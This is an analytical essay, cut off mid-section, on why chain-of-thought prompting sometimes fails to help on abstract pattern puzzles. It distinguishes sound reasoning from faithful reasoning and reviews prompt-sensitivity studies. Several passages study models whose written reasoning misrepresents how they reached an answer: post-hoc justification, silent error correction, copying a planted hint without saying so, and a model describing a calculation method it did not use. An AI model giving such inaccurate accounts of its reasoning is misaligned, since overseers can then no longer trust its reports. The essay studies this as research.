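# When Chain-of-Thought Prompting Does Not Help: Prompt Quality or Unfaithful Reasoning?

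## What do chain-of-thought prompting and faithful reasoning mean?

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a language model to write out intermediate steps before answering. It greatly improves accuracy on many problems but makes almost no difference on others. When it doesn't help, it is unclear whether the problem lies in the prompt or the reasoning.

Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* that techniques that had improved reasoning elsewhere gave no significant help on abstract pattern tasks. One possible explanation, prompt design, is that the model could do the task with better prompts than those tried so far. The other, unfaithful reasoning, is that the model understands the task but fails because it cannot produce faithful intermediate steps. It is hard to judge between these explanations because researchers use "faithful"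 to mean two different things.

### Prompts with and without steps

The usual baseline is direct prompting, in which the experimenter asks for the answer alone, often after showing the model a few solved examples. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared this baseline with its new method by changing only the solved examples. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. In the direct version, the solution was just 11. The model was then asked about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more, and it wrongly answered 27. In the chain-of-thought version, the solution first worked out that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 balls, and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model followed this pattern on the cafeteria question, wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

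Wei and colleagues used the same eight hand-written examples for most of their arithmetic tests. Chain-of-thought prompting improved accuracy only in models of around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with direct prompting. On problems that need a single step, the gain was tiny or negative even for large models. Researchers have therefore seen flat results, where chain-of-thought prompting gives about the same accuracy as direct prompting, since the method was introduced.

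*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the examples are optional. The model was given no solved problems, and its answer was opened with "Let's think step by step". The model first continues from that sentence and writes its reasoning. The experimenter then feeds the question and the reasoning back in, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model completes it. For example, given that Sandy grew 6 carrots and Sam grew 3, the model restated both numbers, wrote that they total 9, and answered 9.

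Kojima and colleagues compared the prompts on MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems, using one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Direct prompting scored 17.7% without examples and 33.8% with eight. The instruction alone, without examples, scored 78.7%, and eight examples with written steps scored 93.0%. The model is long obsolete, but these results explain why people came to expect chain-of-thought prompting to help, and why it seemed to need explaining when it didn't.

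The same instruction did not improve performance on commonsense questions. When asked where one would find a well-used toy car, the model wrote that toy cars are in children's rooms and children's rooms are in houses, and chose "house". The expected answer was "child's room", but Kojima and colleagues still classed the reasoning as correct. Even this early work therefore treated the quality of the steps separately from the score for the answer.

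### Two meanings of "faithful"

The steps in a chain of thought come before the answer, but they may not record how the model reached it. Wei and colleagues called a chain of thought "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", though they added that a full account of the computation behind an answer remained an open question. They also examined the chains behind 50 correct answers that LaMDA, a Google model, gave to school mathematics problems. The steps were logically and mathematically correct in 48 of them, and in the other two the model reached the right number by coincidence. This check tested whether the steps correctly solved the problem, but not whether the model used them to produce its answer.

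Writers have used "faithful" both for reasoning steps that are correct and follow from what came before, and for steps that reflect how the model reached its answer. The first property already has a good name, soundness, so keeping "faithful" for the second avoids most of the confusion.

That is also the older technical usage. Before chain-of-thought prompting existed, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, defined the faithfulness of an explanation of a language-processing system as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They contrasted it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. The worst case may be an explanation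 that convinces the judge but is unfaithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for keeping correctness out of the definition, because an explanation should work as well for a model's wrong predictions as for its right ones. An accurate explanation of a mistake will score poorly on a test that compares explanations with the reasoning people consider correct.

Specialists still switch between the meanings of "faithful". In *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected over 1,000 chains of thought and had two experts label each as faithful or unfaithful. They told the annotators that a faithful chain may contain factual or logical errors, but in their survey of earlier work they list factual mistakes as a form of unfaithfulness.

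The unfaithful-reasoning explanation depends on what "unfaithful" means. If it means that the model cannot write sound steps, the explanation comes close to restating the failure, since a model that follows wrong steps will usually reach a wrong answer. We would still need to explain why the steps were wrong, and a poor prompt is one possible cause. If it means that the steps do not reflect the process that produced the answer, the claim is more interesting but does not by itself explain the failure, because a model could use a good hidden method, write steps that play no part in it, and score very well.

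Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simplifies the process it describes and so must lose information, which makes a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, on a given task or kind of input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses both their definition and this graded view.

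### How a chain of thought can be unfaithful

Shen and colleagues sort unfaithful chains into two kinds. In post-hoc reasoning, the model constructs steps to justify an answer it has already reached. Typical signs are that the chain focuses on points in favor of the chosen option and neglects the alternatives, or that it distorts an earlier conclusion to fit the final answer. A spurious reasoning chain looks coherent, but its steps lack a causal connection to the question or to the answer. Its signs include missing steps, unexplained reversals and irrelevant justifications.

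Post-hoc reasoning could explain why chain-of-thought prompting sometimes fails to improve accuracy. If a model's answer is fixed before it writes any reasoning steps, the steps cannot change that answer, so accuracy should be about the same as with direct prompting. However, this does not explain why the fixed answer would be wrong.

The category of spurious chains is less clear-cut. Nearly half of its cases (47.7%) are chains that skip an essential step, and one of its subtypes consists of chains whose steps are mostly incoherent or irrelevant. These are mostly faults of soundness, because a reader can see them in the argument. A model may in fact have gone straight from the question to the conclusion, in which case a chain with a missing step accurately records its reasoning.

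One of the published examples shows how hard the labeling is. Asked what "coma" originally stood for, a model wrote that the word comes from a Greek word for deep sleep and concluded that it did not stand for anything. The annotators marked the chain as unfaithful because it overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation. Arguably it overturned nothing, since a word borrowed from Greek is not an acronym. Jacovi and Goldberg had advised against using human judgment to assess faithfulness, because people who could tell by reading whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model, and human judges in fact measure plausibility. Shen and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody can observe the internal process directly, so visible signs have to stand in for it. Their two annotators agreed closely in the end, but only after rounds of discussion and after dropping the cases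 they could not resolve. This agreement shows that they applied the same criteria, but not whether the criteria track what happened inside the model.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness by causes instead of textual signs. It calls an explanation faithful if it gives a correct causal abstraction of the computation behind the answer, meaning a simplified causal model that keeps the parts that mattered. The paper splits this definition into four requirements, which a geometry problem can illustrate. Suppose a language model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The squares of the legs add up to 25 + 144 = 169, so by Pythagoras's theorem the third side is 13 cm, and the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

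A single step is causally relevant if it affects the answer. If an experimenter can replace the step with its negation and the model still gives the same answer, the step is not causally relevant. Causal dependence means that the conclusion depends on the written reasoning. Barez and colleagues imagine a prompt that contains a false hint, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model might copy the hint into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning the source. The answer would then depend on the hint rather than on the geometry in the earlier steps. Completeness means that the chain includes every critical cause of the answer, though it need not list every internal operation. Soundness means that the chain follows the standards of correct reasoning.

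Barez and colleagues are not quite consistent about soundness. They write that it is "not a strict requirement", because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but shortly afterwards they call the four properties jointly necessary. The first statement seems better. If soundness were required, an accurate record of a model's mistaken reasoning would not count as faithful, and that is the kind of record someone debugging a model most needs.

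### One problem, four chains

With soundness kept apart, the triangle problem can go four ways. The right answer is 30.

| Written steps | How the model reached its answer | Answer | Sound? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(25 + 144) = 13; 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 | By these steps | 30 (right) | Yes | Yes |
| √(25 + 144) = 16; 5 + 12 + 16 = 33 | By these steps, slip included | 33 (wrong) | No | Yes |
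| √(25 + 144) = 13; 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 | It retrieved a memorized 30 and wrote steps to fit | 30 (right) | Yes | No |
| √(25 + 144) = 16; 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 | A computation missing from the text supplied the 13 | 30 (right) | No | No |

The chain that ends in 33 gives a wrong answer but faithfully records how the model reached it. The model took the third side to be 16, wrote that down and added it. Correcting that number should change the answer to 30. Kojima and colleagues give what may be a real example. The question asked how much more brown sugar than white sugar Victor used, given that he used 0.625 of a scoop of brown and 0.25 of a scoop of white. The model wrote that the two amounts were the same and answered 0. The answer follows from that false step, as it would if the model had relied on it, but the text alone cannot prove that it did.

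The memorized 30 is the opposite case, a right answer with an unfaithful chain. Its text is identical, character for character, to that of the sound and faithful chain. A reader with a pencil can check whether steps are sound, but no amount of reading will separate these two, which is why tests of faithfulness alter the steps or the prompt and watch the answer. Barez and colleagues cite a close relative of this case from work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the internal computation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. Asked how it had found the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. The method it described is perfectly sound, and it leaves out the lookup. (Strictly, this was an explanation after the fact and not a chain of thought.)

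The chain that contains both a 16 and a 13 also follows a documented example. In what Barez and colleagues call silent error correction, a model miscalculates the third side as 16 and later adds a side of 13 without comment. Following the written steps literally would give 33, so something outside them must have produced the answer of 30. Unsound and unfaithful chains can also end in a wrong answer, as with the copied hint of 32.

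Shen and colleagues counted how often answers and chains diverge in their collection, which covers logic, algebra, biomedical questions and questions about common misconceptions. The four models that wrote the chains were all fairly small or built for speed.

| | Chain labeled faithful | Chain labeled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The annotators considered the chain faithful for 48% of the wrong answers and unfaithful for 23% of the right ones. Unfaithful chains were still about twice as common with wrong answers as with right ones. Some of that link may be real, but some probably comes from the labeling, because the annotators counted skipped steps and incoherent arguments as signs of unfaithfulness, and these can also produce wrong answers.

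## What did the 2023 experiments find, and what did their authors conclude?

Gendron and colleagues tested whether language models can reason abstractly, by which they meant finding a general pattern in a few examples (rule induction) and applying it to a new case (rule application). Their puzzles require both steps, but the researchers scored only the final answer, so a wrong answer could come from a failure at either one.

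The models all date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The scores matter here because of what the researchers inferred from them.

### The puzzles

The benchmark has seven sets of puzzles. The researchers wanted rules that a solver could work out from a few basic concepts, without memorized knowledge. Six of the sets look like this:

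| Puzzles | Example | Hidden rule |
|---|---|---|
| List functions (BIG-Bench-F) | [8, 2, 9, 4, 1, 7] → [9, 4, 8, 2, 1, 7] | Swap the first two numbers with the next two |
| Pointer-value retrieval (PVR) | [3, 3, 2, 6, 5, 7, 4, 6, 7, 4, 8] → 5 | Read the first number, skip that many of the others, and return the next one |
| Light puzzles (ACRE) | A gray cube in rubber is visible. The light is off. | Certain objects turn on the light |
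| Shape puzzles (RAVEN) | Medium white hexagon, huge white hexagon, ? → large white hexagon | Each row of a three-by-three grid has the same three sizes |
| Color puzzles (Evals-S) | 13, 17, 1, 6 → Brown, White, Purple, Blue | Each color stands for a rank, from White for the largest number to Purple for the smallest |
| Letter puzzles (Evals-P) | f, [o, z, a, n, g, e, j, f, i, c, l, u, b] → foo | Answer "foo" if the letter is in the list and "bar" if not |

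The seventh set comes from the Abstract Reasoning Challenge (ARC), in which the solver must work out how one grid of colored cells turns into another. The chain-of-thought test did not include ARC or the letter puzzles.

Difficulty varies a good deal within a set. One list function replaces the second number with an 8. Another returns the third, second and first numbers, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers. The model normally had only four examples to work this out from.

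Some light puzzles have no definite answer. In one, the light is on when a red sphere and a yellow cube appear together, and the model has to decide whether the red sphere alone would turn it on. The right answer is "undetermined", because the examples never show either object by itself.

The researchers wrote the light and shape puzzles in two notations. In the symbolic version of this light puzzle, the sphere becomes 35 and the cube becomes 14, while 2 means on, 0 means off and 1 means undetermined. The model receives [35, 14] → 2, and the right answer for [35] is 1. The shape puzzles also come in two formats. In one, the model chooses from eight options, and in the other, it must describe the missing shape.

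The shape puzzles imitate Raven's matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s with many examples online. Gendron and colleagues thought it very likely that the models had trained on some of these examples, and likely that they had trained on some of the list functions too. They suggest that this exposure might explain why GPT-4 did so much better than the other models on these two sets of puzzles.

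### The two prompts

The chain-of-thought test included three models. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 were chat models from OpenAI, and Alpaca-LoRA was a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA with extra training in following instructions.

The direct prompt showed the solved examples and asked for an answer without explanation. The chain-of-thought prompt told the model to find the pattern and apply it, and added: "Describe every step of your reasoning before proposing a solution." The model had to write "ANSWER:" before its solution, and a program then extracted the answer by matching text patterns.

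The solved examples contained inputs and outputs but no written reasoning, so the test used the instruction without the worked chains of reasoning that Wei and colleagues had introduced. Kojima and colleagues had found such chains clearly more effective on arithmetic than the instruction alone.

The request for steps may not have been the only difference between the prompts. The direct prompt for the light puzzles included an explanation that some objects may contain a device that turns on the light. The chain-of-thought wording omits this, so if the experimenters used it unchanged, the models had to reason with less information about the task. The experimenters probably kept at least part of the direct prompt for the list functions, since one of GPT-4's chains repeats its phrase "the final input list".

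The direct prompt did not always prevent reasoning either. GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes explained its answer anyway, and in one published example the explanation came before the answer. This model's baseline therefore included some chain-of-thought answers.

The remaining settings were as follows:

- **Length.** A direct answer could run to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a chain of thought to 512. A chain that exceeded the limit would stop before it reached an answer.
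- **Temperature.** The experimenters set this control, which governs how randomly a model picks its next token, to 0.5. They had noticed that models tended to repeat the same wrong patterns, and hoped that some randomness would lead them to explore more. Varying it from 0 to 1 made little difference in most of their checks, but those checks did not include chain-of-thought prompts.
- **Runs.** Each model answered each set once, because repeated runs would have cost too much.

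### The scores

The table gives the percentage of right answers with direct prompting, followed by the percentage with chain-of-thought prompting.

| Puzzles | Size of set | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | Alpaca-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List functions | 250 | 15.3 → 9.7 | 51.4 → 47.6 | 14.4 → 8.4 |
| Color puzzles | 70 | 18.6 → 13.0 | 30.4 → 14.8 | 0.0 → 2.9 |
| Pointer-value retrieval | 250 | 12.4 → 21.0 | 17.7 → 17.4 | 15.2 → 15.2 |
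| Light puzzles, English | 1,000 | 18.4 → 25.5 | 27.2 → 21.4 | 1.5 → 5.9 |
| Light puzzles, symbols | 1,000 | 44.5 → 34.5 | 51.2 → 39.4 | 12.3 → 11.4 |
| Shape puzzles, English, multiple choice | 1,000 | 27.6 → 25.7 | 69.7 → 59.6 | 8.2 → 0.0 |
| Shape puzzles, symbols, multiple choice | 1,000 | 31.5 → 14.4 | 53.5 → 51.7 | 12.4 → 11.4 |

The sizes are for the full sets, but the experimenters apparently scored some runs on fewer questions. For example, GPT-4's 30.4% on the color puzzles would mean 21.3 right answers out of 70, which is not a whole number.

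Random guessing would score about 33% on the light puzzles, 12.5% on the multiple-choice shape puzzles, and about 10% on pointer-value retrieval, where the answer is a digit. Models could score below chance because they had to write an answer and sometimes wrote nothing usable.

Accuracy fell in 16 of the 21 comparisons, rose in four and stayed the same in one. GPT-4 did worse with written steps in all of its comparisons, though it lost only 0.3 percentage points on pointer-value retrieval.

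GPT-3.5-Turbo had the clearest gains. Written steps raised its score on pointer-value retrieval from 12.4% to 21.0%, and on the light puzzles in English from 18.4% to 25.5%. It also improved on the shape puzzles without answer options, to 30.2% in English and 21.1% in symbols. The other two models' scores on those puzzles stayed level or fell slightly.

The gain on the light puzzles may not reflect better reasoning. Even the higher score is below chance, and the models often replied that they could not tell. The experimenters counted this reply as "undetermined", which is the right answer to some of the puzzles. With written steps, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave this reply more often and its score rose, while GPT-4 gave it less often and its score fell. Changes in how readily the models gave a definite answer may explain part of both results.

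Notation sometimes mattered more than written reasoning steps. With direct prompting, GPT-4 solved 27.2% of the light puzzles when they were written in English and 51.2% when they were written in symbols. The researchers thought the English descriptions might contain distracting information.

### From the scores to "faithful reasoning"

Gendron and colleagues report that chain-of-thought results "are not higher than those obtained with the base models", meaning the same models with direct prompts. This is a fair summary of most of the table, but it doesn't distinguish scores that barely changed from scores that dropped by more than ten points. Their discussion mentions the drop on the multiple-choice shape puzzles but not the drop on the light puzzles, where GPT-4 lost almost 12 points in the symbolic version.

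They then conclude that "the quality of the prompt has little impact on the answer quality". In the 2023 preprint, they add that this "hints" that the models can understand the task, and that the failures are due to "their ability to provide faithful reasoning". (They clearly mean inability.)

The inference takes up only two sentences, so several of its steps are missing. Written out in full, it might go like this:

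1. Chain-of-thought prompting did not raise accuracy above direct prompting.
2. A chain-of-thought prompt is a better prompt than a direct one.
3. So the quality of the prompt has little effect on the quality of the answer.
4. A model that misunderstood the task would do better with a better prompt.
5. So the models understand the task.
6. A model that understands a task and still fails must be failing at the reasoning.
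7. So the models fail because they cannot provide faithful reasoning.

The text contains only the odd-numbered steps. The others are assumptions the argument needs, and each is open to doubt.

The assumption that a chain-of-thought prompt is better rests on results from other tasks. If writing out steps lowers accuracy on pattern puzzles, the chain-of-thought prompt is arguably the worse of the two for these puzzles. The experiment would then have compared a prompt with a worse one, which does not show how much a better prompt could raise accuracy.

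It is also unclear why asking for written steps should help a model that misunderstands the task. "Describe every step" does not explain what a pointer is or what makes the light turn on. The model could still misunderstand the task and get the same score, so an unchanged score is equally consistent with understanding and misunderstanding. Alpaca-LoRA is probably an example of this. It scored exactly the same on pointer-value retrieval with both prompts, but in the published examples it continued the list of examples instead of describing steps.

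It is more plausible to assume that only reasoning can fail once a model understands the task, but "reasoning" could mean finding the rule, applying it, or accurately describing how it did either. Concluding that the model failed to reason *faithfully* requires evidence about which of these went wrong, and accuracy scores alone cannot provide it.

### A different bottleneck in the conclusion

In the paper's conclusion, Gendron and colleagues give another diagnosis, placing the bottleneck in "the recognition of new unseen abstract patterns". They again reject the idea that the models misunderstood the task or the prompt. Their diagnosis concerns rule induction and does not use the word "faithful".

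It also draws on evidence besides the chain-of-thought scores. The models did poorly even when the right answer was among the options they were given. When the experimenters asked for computer programs instead of answers, the programs almost always ran but usually computed the wrong thing. Giving the models solved examples along with their rules helped little or not at all.

Whether the two diagnoses agree depends on what "faithful" means. Suppose a model considers three possible rules, settles on a wrong one, and accurately records these steps in its text. Its reasoning is faithful in the sense that the text reflects how it reached the answer, but it has still failed to recognize the pattern. In this sense of "faithful", the conclusion can be right while the earlier claim about faithful reasoning is wrong.

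If "faithful" means sound, the diagnoses are compatible, because failed pattern recognition explains the unsound steps. A model that has not recognized the pattern will generate a false rule, and a chain built on a false rule is unsound.

The researchers do not define the word, but the context suggests they mean soundness. They illustrate it with examples in the appendix, where their comments are mostly about whether the reasoning is correct. They call chains "flawed" because the proposed rule does not match the puzzle's own examples, and they complain that a more detailed chain was no more truthful. They did not test faithfulness in the stricter sense by altering a written step and checking whether the answer changed.

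One comment in the preprint's appendix comes close to the stricter sense. GPT-4 had solved a list function by naming the right rule in its first line, and the researchers observed that the rest of the chain played no part in discovering it. They thought this "rush to the solution", which resembles post-hoc reasoning, could explain some of GPT-4's errors, but they were not convinced that it explained most of them.

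The sentence about faithful reasoning therefore most likely means that the models understood the task but could not reason soundly about it. A proposed explanation for this appears only in the conclusion.

### What changed in the published version

The paper appeared in 2024 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), with the inference only slightly reworded. The sentence about prompt quality is unchanged. In the next sentence, "the task" has become "the instructions" in the claim that the models "can understand the instructions", and the stated cause is now their "unability to provide faithful reasoning", which corrects the preprint's missing negative.

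Replacing "task" with "instructions" makes the claim easier to defend. A model can understand that it should find a rule, apply it and give its answer in a certain format without knowing what kind of rule to look for. Usable programs and properly formatted answers are good evidence that a model understood the instructions, but much weaker evidence that it understood the puzzle.

Gendron and colleagues did not carry the change into their conclusion, which still rules out "a lack of understanding of the task or the prompt". They did make it more cautious by replacing the preprint's claim that the experiments "show" where the bottleneck lies with "we argue" in the conference version. They also now cite the programs that ran but gave wrong answers as support.

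The conference version also omits a remark that was hard to reconcile with the inference. The preprint's discussion of the light puzzles says that GPT-3.5-Turbo and Text-Davinci-3, another OpenAI model, "attempt to reason about the task but fail to comprehend it". GPT-3.5-Turbo was one of the three models in the chain-of-thought test, so the remark contradicts the preprint's claim in another section that the model showed understanding.

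In a short summary on a project page, Gendron and colleagues report that the models could not generalize to unseen chains of reasoning, and that prompting methods were "not sufficient" to adapt them to abstract tasks. This is a weaker claim than that prompt quality has little impact, since a better prompt could raise accuracy considerably and still not be sufficient. They do not mention faithful reasoning in the summary.

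## Does a flat result show that the prompt does not matter?

A flat result shows that two particular prompts worked about equally well. Gendron and colleagues concluded much more broadly that the quality of the prompt has little impact on the answer. Two prompts per puzzle are too few to support that conclusion, and on several puzzles the two prompts gave clearly different scores.

This supports the prompt-design explanation but does not establish it. To show that a prompt was at fault, someone has to find a better one, and the evidence that wording matters a great deal is weaker than it looked in 2023.

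### What one extra prompt can show

A model's accuracy with any one prompt is a lower bound on the best accuracy it can reach by prompting. If A(p) is the accuracy with prompt p, then max A(p) ≥ A(p₁) for any prompt p₁ we try, where the maximum is over all possible prompts.

The effect of prompt quality is the gap in scores between the best prompt and the worst, and testing two prompts gives only a lower bound on that gap as well. GPT-4 solved 69.7% of the multiple-choice shape puzzles in English with the direct prompt and 59.6% with written steps. Leaving chance aside for the moment, its best possible score is at least 69.7% and the gap is at least 10.1 points, but either could be higher. Equal scores would have shown only that the gap is at least zero, which is true of every model on every task.

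With direct prompts, the GPT-3 model tested by Kojima and colleagues solved at most about a third of the arithmetic problems, whether or not the prompt included solved examples. Adding "Let's think step by step" more than doubled that share. An experimenter who had tried only direct prompts might have wrongly concluded that the model could do no better than a third.

The problem with the lower-bound argument is that it applies to every failure on every task. However many prompts have failed, someone can say that a working prompt has yet to be found, and in one sense they will always be correct, because nearly any model will give the answer if the prompt contains it. The prompt-design explanation is only interesting if it is limited to prompts that someone could write without knowing the answer. For pattern puzzles, it must also exclude prompts that state the hidden rule, because they leave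 the model with nothing to discover.

### The scores were mixed, not flat

Some of the differences between the two prompts were probably chance. A model that is right half the time will not get exactly 125 out of 250 questions right, just as 250 coin tosses rarely give exactly 125 heads. The standard error measures how large such accidents typically are. If a model scores p₁ with one prompt and p₂ with the other, on n questions each, the standard error of the difference is

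√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

For GPT-4 on the 250 list functions, p₁ is 0.514 and p₂ is 0.476, which gives a standard error of about 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. The score fell by only 3.8 points, so chance alone could easily explain the fall. The same calculation leads to a different conclusion on the larger sets.

| Model and puzzles | Questions | Direct → with steps (%) | Change (points) | Standard error (points) | Change in standard errors |
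|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, list functions | 250 | 51.4 → 47.6 | −3.8 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4, shapes in English, multiple choice | 1,000 | 69.7 → 59.6 | −10.1 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, shapes in symbols, multiple choice | 1,000 | 31.5 → 14.4 | −17.1 | 1.8 | 9.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, shapes in English, no options | 1,000 | 22.6 → 30.2 | +7.6 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

The two GPT models each took nine versions of the puzzles, including the shape puzzles without answer options, which makes 18 comparisons. Ten of these show a change of more than two standard errors. GPT-3.5-Turbo had four gains and two losses of that size, and GPT-4 had four losses. The other eight changes are too small to interpret. A change of more than two standard errors arises by chance only about one time in 20, so chance alone would produce about one such change in 18 comparisons.

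This calculation treats the two conditions as independent samples, although the models answered the same questions under both prompts. It therefore probably overstates the uncertainty, because a puzzle that is hard with one prompt tends to be hard with the other. Comparing the results question by question would cancel out some of that noise. For the light puzzles, the calculation may instead understate the uncertainty, because the original set asks four questions about each group of observations, and 1,000 such questions may carry less information than 1,000 unrelated ones. Neither correction is likely to eliminate a change of nine standard errors.

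Even where the result looks flat, the estimate is imprecise. For GPT-4 on the list functions, the 95% range for the true change runs from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 5. The data therefore do not rule out a modest benefit from this chain-of-thought prompt, and they rule out even less about other prompts.

Asking for steps did not help overall, so "little impact" in the 2023 inference would be a fair description of the scores if it only meant "no consistent improvement". But the same prompt raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score by 8 points on one version of the shape puzzles and lowered it by 17 on another. The prompt therefore affects the score, and an experimenter who wants the best score from the model has good reason to care which prompt to use.

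### The same puzzle in another notation

The study contains a larger prompt effect than any of these. With direct prompting, GPT-4 scored 24 points higher on the light puzzles when they were written in symbols rather than English, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26 points higher. Text-Davinci-3 rose from 9.8% to 42.7%. For GPT-4, the difference is about 11 standard errors and twice the largest change that asking for steps made to its score on those puzzles.

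The better notation depended on the puzzle, and the results would have been hard to guess in advance. GPT-4 did better on the shape puzzles in English than in symbols, both with answer options (69.7% against 53.5%) and without them (41.0% against 33.0%). GPT-3.5-Turbo did better with symbols when it had answer options and with English when it did not.

In one shape puzzle, the missing shape was a large red triangle, which was option A. GPT-4 chose A when the puzzle was in English and F when letters stood for the sizes, colors and shapes. Four of the five models in this example changed their answers when the notation changed. Gendron and colleagues comment that "the input format has a high impact on the generation", which is in some tension with their statement that the quality of the prompt has little impact.

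They reconcile the two by counting the sensitivity itself as a failure of abstract reasoning, since a solver that had formed an abstract idea of the puzzle would see the same pattern in either notation. On this view, the prompt matters because the model reasons poorly. This is reasonable, and it means that a prompt effect does not automatically favor the prompt-design explanation. The effect still matters for measurement, because someone who had tested GPT-4 only on the English light puzzles would have put it below random guessing, when it could solve about half of them.

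The comparison does not isolate the effect of notation, though. Only the English version explained the hidden devices, and it was also the version on which GPT-4 often replied that it could not tell. Some of the 24 points may therefore come from the instructions, or from how readily the model gave a definite answer.

### How much does wording matter?

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested different prompt formats on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They kept each task's instructions and solved examples the same and varied only details that should not matter, such as colons, spaces, capital letters and whether a list runs A, B, C or I, II, III.

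The differences were startling. On one task, which asked for the type of stereotype in a short passage, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. For LLaMA-2-13B, one of Meta's models, equivalent formats differed by up to 76 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which Gendron and colleagues also tested, was steadier. Across 320 formats, the gap between its best and worst had a median of 6.4 points, but it reached 14.8 points or more on a quarter of the tasks and 56 points on one. (The best and worst of 320 formats will differ somewhat by luck alone, so the large gaps say more than the median does.)

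Sclar and colleagues also found that a format that suited one model often did not suit another, so giving every model the same prompt does not treat them equally. When they made two successive small edits to a format, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about 33% of cases, which is what random shuffling would give. A researcher who tweaks a prompt a few times and sees no improvement has therefore learned little about how good the best format is. Sclar and colleagues describe the gaps they found with ten formats per task as lower bounds, and estimate that trying ten more would widen the gap by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks.

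Later work suggests that many of these numbers reflect how researchers scored the answers rather than what the models could do, which weakens the case for the prompt-design explanation. Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) gave seven models 12 differently worded prompts on six benchmarks and scored many of the tests in two ways. One way was to use the usual automatic methods, which either look for an answer in a fixed form or ignore what the model writes and compare the probabilities it gives to the answer options. The other was to have another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

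The largest contrast came from Gemma-2, a small Google model, on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when scored by option probabilities. When the judge scored it, accuracy was about 90% with a standard deviation of half a point, so the model could apparently answer most of the questions whichever prompt was used.

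Hua and colleagues checked the judge against people, who marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. For 73% of the questions, people marked the 12 answers either all right or all wrong. On a set of mathematics problems, a program that recognized equivalent formulas gave results about as stable as the judge's, so good scoring does not always require a language model.

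I think this is the best available reason to doubt that wording explains much of the 2023 failure, at least for models trained to follow instructions. But the 12 prompts were paraphrases that left the content of the task alone, so they provide little evidence about prompts that add an explanation, a strategy or better examples. "Let's think step by step" was such an addition, and it raised the score of Kojima and colleagues' model by 61 points. Individual answers also changed, even though the averages were stable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the prompt made a difference to 48% of the questions that people checked. These changes largely canceled out, so each prompt led to a similar number of correct answers, but not always on the same questions.

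Scoring errors can hide a difference between prompts as easily as they can create one. They may also have pushed scores in both directions in the study by Gendron and colleagues, which extracted answers by matching text patterns. In one of their examples, Alpaca-LoRA chose option A and then described a hexagon, although option A was a triangle. The scoring program matched only the letter and counted the answer as correct. The scores far below chance hint that it also marked some correct answers as wrong. A later version of GPT-4 got 0% on pointer-value retrieval with direct prompting, where guessing digits at random would have got about 25 of the 250 right. When the experimenters asked the same model to write a program instead, it got 15.2%. The model may have systematically misunderstood the direct task, or it may have answered in a form that the scoring program could not read.

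In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested chain-of-thought prompting itself by asking eight models 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, 25 times with each prompt. Gendron and colleagues had run each test once. Models without built-in reasoning improved modestly on average when the prompt asked for steps, but their answers became more variable. Reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, gained very little and took 20–80% longer. A small average effect is thus normal for recent models. For reasoning models, an obvious explanation is that they already write steps without being asked, so the small gain need not reflect the quality of their reasoning.

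### Changing the model's state instead of its prompt

Instead of searching for a better prompt, researchers can change the model's internal computation directly. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They changed a hidden state, the list of numbers that a model computes at one position in the text and one layer of the network on the way to choosing its next token. They tested the models on 9,120 questions from 25 tasks, including arithmetic, logic and jokes.

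For each question, they proceeded as follows:

1. They had the model answer with a chain of thought, and saved its hidden state at every token of the chain.
2. They ran the same question with a direct prompt. Just before the answer, they replaced the model's hidden state with one of the saved states and let it continue. They repeated this for every saved state.
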